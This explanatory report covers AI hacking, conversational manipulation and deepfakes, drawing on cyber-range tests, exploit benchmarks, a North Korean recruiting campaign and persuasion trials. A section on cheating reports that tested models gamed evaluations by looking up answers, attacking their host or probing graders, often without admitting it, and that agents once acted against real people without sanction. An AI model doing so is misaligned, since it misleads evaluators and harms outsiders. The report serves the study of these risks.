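# Harmful AI capabilities: hacking, manipulation through conversation, and misleading synthetic content

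## What the three capabilities are and how they differ

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of tasks on request, such as writing, programming, translating and making pictures. Most are built on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it plans, uses software tools, reads the results and continues.

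Researchers and governments have worried in particular about the misuse of AI systems that can break into computers, manipulate people in conversation, or produce synthetic content (text, images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered) that passes for real. Unlike building a biological or chemical weapon, using these capabilities requires no materials beyond a computer and an internet connection. The three are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same crime, but they act on different things, and knowing whether each has worked requires different evidence.

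Hacking acts on a computer system. The attacker finds a flaw in some software and writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A machine can confirm the result. In a typical test, examiners put a secret string in a file that only an intruder could read, and the model must return the string to show that it broke in. A fluent account of a break-in is not enough. This check is useful because language models produce many plausible exploits that fail. In October 2026, after the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online that did not work, and defenders had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

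Manipulation is a kind of persuasion, which is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. It works by bypassing or impairing a person's judgement, for instance through deceit or pressure. A transcript can't confirm that manipulation succeeded, because success is a change in what someone believes or does. Researchers have to measure people's beliefs or behaviour and compare them with those of people who didn't have the conversation. Even then, good arguments may have caused the change, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative".

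Misleading synthetic content falsifies the photographs, recordings and messages that people use to work out what happened and whom they are dealing with. It succeeds when someone takes it for authentic. This is narrower than persuasion, because a viewer can believe a deepfake (a synthetic image or recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not) and keep every opinion they had before. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as a machine can change a person's mind without faking anything. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 Google investigated a platform for automating influence campaigns that used prompts to get local slang and deliberate typing errors from models, and added grain to images so that they would pass for phone snapshots. These techniques were meant to make the content seem authentic, which is separate from whether it changed any reader's mind.

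| Capability | What it acts on | What confirms success | Legitimate use of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A computer system | The machine: the exploit runs, or protected data comes out | Finding and repairing flaws before criminals use them |
| Manipulation through conversation | A person's reasoning | A change in belief or behaviour that bypassed the person's judgement, measured against people who did not have the conversation | Tutoring, health advice, honest argument |
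| Misleading synthetic content | The evidence people use to learn what happened | Someone takes the fake for authentic | Film effects, dubbing, replacement voices for people who have lost their own |

The last column is a large part of why these capabilities are hard to limit. Companies pay specialists to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses, and programmers have published free AI agents that do some of this work. In 2026, several groups of attackers used the same agents to attack other people's networks without the owners' permission.

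*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which predates today's chatbots, sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. It placed hacking under digital security, and targeted propaganda and fabricated video under political security. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focused on the model itself rather than on kinds of misuse. It argued that one general model might hold several dangerous capabilities at once, such as offensive hacking and individually tailored disinformation, and that its developer might not discover them before release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed capabilities to test for. The list had one entry for cyber-offence, one for deception, and one for persuasion and manipulation together, but none for fabricated media. The *International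 AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to the division in the table. Its part on malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, and cyberattacks separately, alongside biological and chemical weapons.

### The fake recruiters of MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

A real campaign shows how the three capabilities fit together and how easily observers can overestimate AI's role. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a series of intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Google attributes them to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, its name for a suspected North Korean cluster (a set of incidents that analysts believe to be the work of one group). *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) rightly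 keeps the word "suspected", which some of the general press dropped.

The campaign began with synthetic content. The attackers created profiles for nonexistent recruiters, using photographs that carried SynthID, a watermark. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to an image and that software can later detect. It is strong evidence that AI generated the photographs, and creating them is the only step in the public account that an AI system clearly carried out.

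Next, the "recruiters" steered people to imitation meeting sites, where the attackers used a trick known as ClickFix. In a ClickFix attack, the attacker tells the victim about a technical fault and offers a fix, which consists of running the attacker's commands on the victim's own computer. Here the attackers disguised the commands as diagnostic scripts, and the targets ran them. This was manipulation in the full sense, since it planted a false belief and led people to act against their own interest. But the published findings do not show that a chatbot wrote or spoke the recruiters' lines. On the evidence so far, people did.

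After breaking in, the attackers moved into the companies' internal code repositories and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Whenever a developer then started the agent, this also triggered the download of SOMBERMEME, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return. The attackers also created access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help them blend in, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which draws on Google's text.

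In this last step, the attackers abused the start-up settings of Claude Code, which the victims used, much as they might have abused those of any other program that developers open daily. The step should not be classed as AI hacking, because it did not require a model to find a flaw or write an exploit. It is unknown whether the attackers had a model's help with the backdoor itself. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) similarly notes that the photographs do not establish that autonomous AI carried out every step, and that the public account names no victims and gives no figure for losses. Google's report also describes a system that writes and launches exploits with no human involved, but that system is unrelated to these attacks, and nobody has reported that an AI robbed cryptocurrency firms by itself.

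AI supplied the faces, and people apparently did the rest. A similar fraud gives a rough idea of how much the faces mattered. The FBI says that an operation it calls FaceStealer took more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to Biometric Update's *North Korean hackers steal faces for crypto fraud and cyberattacks*. Those attackers also invite people to fake video meetings, invent a microphone fault and supply a harmful fix. But the faces on the screen mostly come from real webcam footage of earlier victims, and the group had gathered more than 900 such recordings. The fraud evidently makes a lot of money without synthetic content. AI seems to increase the number of people the attackers can impersonate. FaceStealer increasingly uses generated video of prominent executives, because it doesn't require breaking into their devices first. An invented recruiter has a similar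 advantage over a stolen photograph, because there is no real person to complain.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and harm

People arguing about dangerous AI often misunderstand each other because one means what a system can do and the other means what it has done. Four terms distinguish the two.

A capability is something a system can do when someone tries to get it to. A model that breaks into a test server when testers give it good tools and clear instructions has a hacking capability, even if it would refuse the same request from an ordinary user.

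Propensity is how often a system does something under stated conditions. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of persuading a person to take one side of a question. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Counting the manipulative moves in the second condition measures the model's propensity when it isn't told to manipulate, and comparing the two conditions shows how much the instructions matter. Propensity differs from efficacy, which is how far an attempt changes what people believe or do, so a model might flatter and frighten people constantly without influencing any of them.

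Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than without it. Suppose two groups of novices try to break into the same practice network, and only one may use a model. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 10 per cent without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A very capable model can give little uplift to an expert, or to anyone who could have found the same help with a search engine.

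Harm is the damage that people actually suffer. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) documents harm from another North Korean campaign, including the theft of at least $10.71 million. These totals alone do not show how much of the harm was due to AI. A capability can also exist for a long time before anyone does damage with it.

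Who can use a capability depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and users send requests to it. The developer can therefore refuse requests, filter answers, watch for abuse and ban accounts. With Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, Google combines safety training with software that screens requests and replies and monitors that track the model's reasoning and actions. Anyone can download, run and modify the numerical parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can train it to refuse requests, but users can undo that training on their own machines, unmonitored, and no one can recall the copies. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time.

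Criminals also gain access to closed models by breaking into companies' cloud accounts, then use that access or resell it. Help Net Security reports fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. This access ends when someone notices, whereas access to a downloaded model can't be cut off. One botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working.

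### Four kinds of evidence

A count of incidents adds up reported cases, victims or losses. It can show the scale of a problem, which a single story cannot, and it can show a trend. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* gives Google's monthly figures for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched: at least 8 a month in 2025, 11 a month in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. The number would rise if attackers had better models, but also if defenders had become better at noticing attacks, so the count alone doesn't explain the increase. Mislabeled incidents also make counts inaccurate. If victims of FaceStealer reported deepfakes, for example, a count of deepfake fraud would include many genuine recordings.

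Case reports describe one incident or campaign in detail, and usually come from the company that investigated it. A good one proves that something has happened at least once and shows how each step led to the next. It is weak evidence of how common the thing is, because investigators mainly see attackers who make mistakes. Google, for example, learned of an exploit-writing system from a server that its operator had left exposed. Investigators also sometimes cannot establish what part AI played. In February 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, described an attack in which the target remembered seeing a deepfake of a cryptocurrency executive on a fake Zoom call. The investigators could not verify this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Deepfake Video Calls to Target Crypto Firms*. The companies that publish these reports also often have a commercial interest,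 because they sell protection against such attacks.

Only a randomised experiment can properly establish cause. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a model or do something else, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the conversation. These experiments are less realistic, though, because researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. They instead measured small shifts in belief and small commitments of money. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", and these experiments have to stop well short of that. Experiments with people are also slow. The detailed results on Gemini 3 Pro appeared in March 2026, and by November Google was selling access to Gemini 4 Carbon.

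A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and a laboratory can run one on a new model within days. Benchmarks work well for hacking because the score can depend on whether the exploit ran. A success proves the capability under the test conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence because better tools or instructions might have revealed more ability. Neither result shows what would happen on a live network with defenders at work. For synthetic content, a benchmark can measure how well detection software separates known fakes from real items, but testing whether the fakes fool people requires human viewers. Benchmarks are weakest on manipulation. They can record how often a model lies or flatters, but manipulation succeeds only if a person gives in, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, and tests on simulated people are informative only to the extent that the simulation is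 realistic.

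## Tests of hacking ability on tasks, simulated networks and novice users

In a hacking test, an agent gets a command line, a target and a goal, such as retrieving a secret string. It first finds out which machines answer on the network and what software they run. It then guesses at a weakness, such as a server that still has its factory password, and tests the guess by running a command or a short program and reading the result. Most guesses are wrong, but each failure narrows the search, and the agent can reuse what it learns. For example, a password from one machine may open another. The agent continues until it reaches the goal or hits the testers' limit.

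Testers set that limit in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool, or in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A low limit stops agents that are still making progress, which is the main reason more computing per attempt raises scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models for dangerous capabilities since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a model that was still making progress on a simulated company network at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If one run in ten succeeds and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and an intruder needs only one. Real runs are probably not fully independent, because a model may get stuck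 at the same place every time.

A hacking score depends on the model, its computing budget and its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. A larger budget only helps a model that can use it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models up to 300 turns to exploit flaws in a browser's engine, and the weaker ones stalled with widely varying amounts of that budget left. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold, which raised the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

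### Short tasks and time horizons

AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles that each test one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a human would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time consist of 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

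The best models solved fewer than 9 per cent of the apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, AISI measured a 73 per cent success rate on expert tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. That test allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the cap on AISI's early tests, so the result isn't fully comparable with those from earlier years.

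Success rates are hard to compare between sets of tasks, and they stop being informative once models solve nearly every task. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

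The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It starts with human times: AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Testers then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve on which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

The fit gives a, which is higher for a better model, and b, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the horizon t, where log t = (a − ln 4) / b. Fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of each period's best models then gives a doubling time.

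In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and to more than an hour and a half at the second. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was dropped from the data, so the acceleration doesn't depend on any one model. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

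AISI couldn't say by how much, because its tasks weren't hard enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. When a model's success rate never drops, there is almost no data for estimating b, and the curve could cross 80 per cent nearly anywhere beyond the longest task. Testers call such a test saturated. AISI can calculate a horizon only because its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps scores low enough. The horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens, and are mainly useful for comparing models.

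### The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Real intrusions chain many steps together, which short tasks don't test, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four sections of a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The builders planted the weaknesses that the attack relies on. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

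In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed twice as many full attacks, with no new model release in between. That version also finished Cooling Tower, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as a simulated industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck among the ordinary office computers there, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

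*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in July by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's parameters, so anyone can download it.

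AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The agent starts without login details and has to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in its place on Windows networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate Windows account systems for corporate, management and research work, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The builders, who included the security company SpecterOps, did not deliberately include a way to reach the hash. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera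 la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
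| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results above on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating system internals, and they built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this kind of work on its earlier ranges.

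Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 75 per cent, twelve straight successes would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. AISI used the same network in all twelve runs, so the result doesn't show that the model would break into most company networks.

The main caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The agents still had no login details and had to defeat the inner defences. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once they can reach internal systems,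 but weak evidence of whether they can get that far from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The absence of defenders probably matters more for real attacks. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, that could notice an intruder over 15 hours and cut it off. AISI also disabled the safeguards that ordinary customers would face. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields login secrets, was off because it works badly inside nested virtual machines. This is a real gap, since the exercise was about stealing a login secret. The network was also small, with no cloud services or staff.

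Many real networks, though, are messier and easier to enter than simulated ones, and the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks unaided.

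### Writing exploits for a browser engine

The ranges mix many skills, so a failed run doesn't show which one was missing. ExploitBench tests a single skill in detail, turning a known flaw into an exploit. Lee and Brumley collected 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome and Edge. Google had already repaired all of them, and the agent receives the repair, which shows where the flaw was. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws. Exploiting known flaws is still a realistic threat, since attackers can use a repaired flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

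ExploitBench has 16 checkpoints in five tiers, whereas earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success. The agent must first reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw. Next it must gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain damage, and then of memory outside the sandbox. In the top tier, the agent runs code of its choice. A program checks each claim with fresh random values. For instance, to prove it can read forbidden memory, an exploit must return a number that the grader has just hidden there. The exploit must pass three rounds in a row, so that a lucky guess or a copied address isn't enough.

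In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview got its own code to run on 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. The two would have looked fairly close if a crash had counted as success, because Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered 27. None of the other seven models got its own code to run on any flaw. Most of them either never got from a crash to control of memory, or did but could not escape the sandbox.

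The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the joint UK-US test in July, leading US models used 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones, so a model that can work through a badly defended network may still be unable to break well-protected software.

### What a success costs

Reports on these tests often give the cost per run, but an attacker would care about the cost per success, which on average is the cost per run divided by the success rate. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded in one run out of ten would cost about $850 per completed attack.

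However, one success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the cost per success could be anywhere from roughly $190 to tens of thousands of dollars. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so the cost per success is the cost of a run.

The cost of an exploit also has to include the failed runs. GPT-5.5 produced its one complete V8 exploit in a run that cost $17.80, but Lee and Brumley ran that set-up three times on each of the 41 flaws, at an average of $10 a run, so the exploit took about $1,200 of computing. Mythos Preview averaged $204 a run. Its 123 runs cost about $25,000 and produced exploits for 18 flaws, or roughly $1,400 per flaw. Google has offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, so even with the failures included, Mythos Preview was cheap compared with skilled human work.

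### Hardened networks and hardened products

In September 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, published findings that seem to conflict with Zero Energy. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run.

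Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite, so the predictions are rough. During testing, the model found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server.

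Both findings can be true because "hardened" covers different things. Irregular set its challenges on particular products, and a well-made product may have no way in. A network consists of many products, accounts and settings, and an attacker can combine a small weakness in one with information from another. AISI saw the models do this on Zero Energy, where the router error, missing patches and a disabled protection also helped them. A single layer of protection can also matter a lot. In one of Irregular's cases, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and ran its own code there, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Against an ordinary browser, the model would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

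Irregular also tested evasion, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 52 per cent. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely. Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so evasion, which apparently hadn't improved, mattered little there. A test with active defenders might show a much smaller jump between the two models. Irregular's negative result should be read cautiously, though, because it predates GPT-6.2 Astra and these scores have been changing within months.

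### Cheating by models

Automated scoring can confirm that an agent returned the secret string, but it can't always determine how the agent got it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Some models searched the internet for published solutions. Others attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it leaked the answer. Exploiting the router error on Zero Energy was different, because the router was part of the target network and intruders look for such errors.

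Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI used another language model to look for the attempts and treats its counts as minimums. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

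Attempts to cheat don't translate directly into inflated scores. But suppose a model returns the secret in 40 of 100 runs and found it online in 10 of those 40. Its real success rate is at most 30 per cent, and an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing and believes that no successful cheat remains in its figures, but cheating significantly affected the results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

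Good test design removes some of the opportunities to cheat. In early versions of ExploitBench, agents could read the grader's secrets from disk or fake a crash by exiting with the right error code, and Lee and Brumley blocked both. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which prevents agents from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker would have access. AISI had allowed access in an earlier exercise for that reason, and agents took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

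### Novices with chatbots, then agents

All of these tests measure what a model can do when specialists use it. Testing for uplift, meaning whether a model makes an unskilled person dangerous, requires experiments with people. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, some novices and others with technical skills, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three complete attack chains, which involved finding flaws, exploiting operating systems and moving through networks.

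The chatbots did not make novices capable hackers. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on finishing a chain were not statistically significant, and with 157 people split by AI access and skill, an 18-point gap can arise by chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that result was not significant either.

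AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on, but did little for the later steps. Refusals also slowed novices down. Models refused at least one request from half of the novices with AI, and 40 per cent of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models that anyone could buy access to (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze. In the first study, people had spent up to eight hours on these challenges with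 a chatbot's help, and nearly all had failed the harder ones.

With a chatbot, the novice still has to run the commands, interpret the errors and decide what to try next. An agent does all of this, so the novice no longer needs to tell a useful error message from a useless one. This probably explains much of the change. But RAND switched from chatbots to agents and from 2025 models to 2026 ones at the same time, so its results don't show how much each switch contributed.

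The second study also included no novices. The researchers typed the prompts themselves, so they measured the agent's capability and inferred the uplift to novices. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so its recorded time slightly overstates its speed. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That goes beyond their data, because a real novice has to choose a target, and someone may be monitoring it. For unmonitored, unpatched systems, the extrapolation seems small because the agent needed so little from the user.

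## Randomised experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Experiments on persuasion can be large because a conversation takes about ten minutes and each participant costs a few pounds. The largest trial had almost 77,000 participants, compared with 157 in RAND's study of novice hackers, and could detect effects of less than one point on a 100-point scale.

### How a persuasion trial works

A participant reads a political statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a control group or to a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards they rate the statement again. In some trials the researchers invite people back weeks later for a third rating.

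The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second scores. Suppose both groups start at 40, the conversation group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group shows that scores would have risen by 2 points anyway. A good control is a chat with an AI about a non-political topic, in case talking to any chatbot makes people more agreeable.

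The first score is useful because people's views differ from each other far more than a conversation changes them. Adjusting for each person's first score can remove most of this variation. If the first and second scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance, so at r = 0.9 a trial needs only about a fifth as many people for the same precision. Recent methodological work in political science supports asking the same question twice, although doing so might reveal to participants what the researchers hope to see. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used this approach for three policy questions in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

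Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, and a third of that remains after a month. The lasting effect is 3.3 points. This is an average movement along a scale, not the percentage of voters who will switch sides. Someone can go from 80 to 70 without changing their vote. The effect also applies only to people who had the conversation. If one voter in twenty had it, the average movement across the electorate would be about 0.17 points. In a real election, the other side would also be trying to move the same people back.

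### Size, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these trials, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant to find out which affected persuasion most.

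| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 | 10.6 (predicted for the largest models of the time) |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
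| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive among the open models that the team had further trained in an identical way. Size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked among commercial models, which each developer trains further in its own way. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably about equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing to get that gain from size alone. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training, so outsiders can't tell what caused the difference.

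Personalisation did much less than many people had feared after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy was said to have used voters' data to target political messages. Some models received the participant's first score and their explanation of it. In other versions, the training also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring assumes different groups respond differently to the same message. If the same arguments move most people by similar amounts, knowing who someone is adds little. However, even a model without personal data could respond to the participant's replies, so the trial measured only the value of knowing more than the conversation reveals.

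The instructions that emphasised facts and evidence worked best of the eight sets tested. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than telling it to use moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

### How a reward model picks the more persuasive reply

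Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two ways of training models for persuasion. In the first, they trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this training had no significant effect on persuasion. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how opinions had changed. This produced a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a reply will change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

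This works only if the drafts differ and the reward model can tell which are better. If the drafts' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and correlates with the reward model's scores at ρ, choosing the top-scoring draft of 12 gains about 1.63 × ρ × σ on average. The team suspects that commercial models write more uniform drafts. A smaller σ would explain why those models gained so much less.

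With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This suggests that a group with little computing power could get around the safeguards on commercial models. But the group would also need a reward model. The one used here was a version of a large commercial model, and its training required tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after scores, which are hard to get. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, kept most of the transcripts from a later set of experiments private, partly because people could use scored transcripts to train persuasive models.

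### Why accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose

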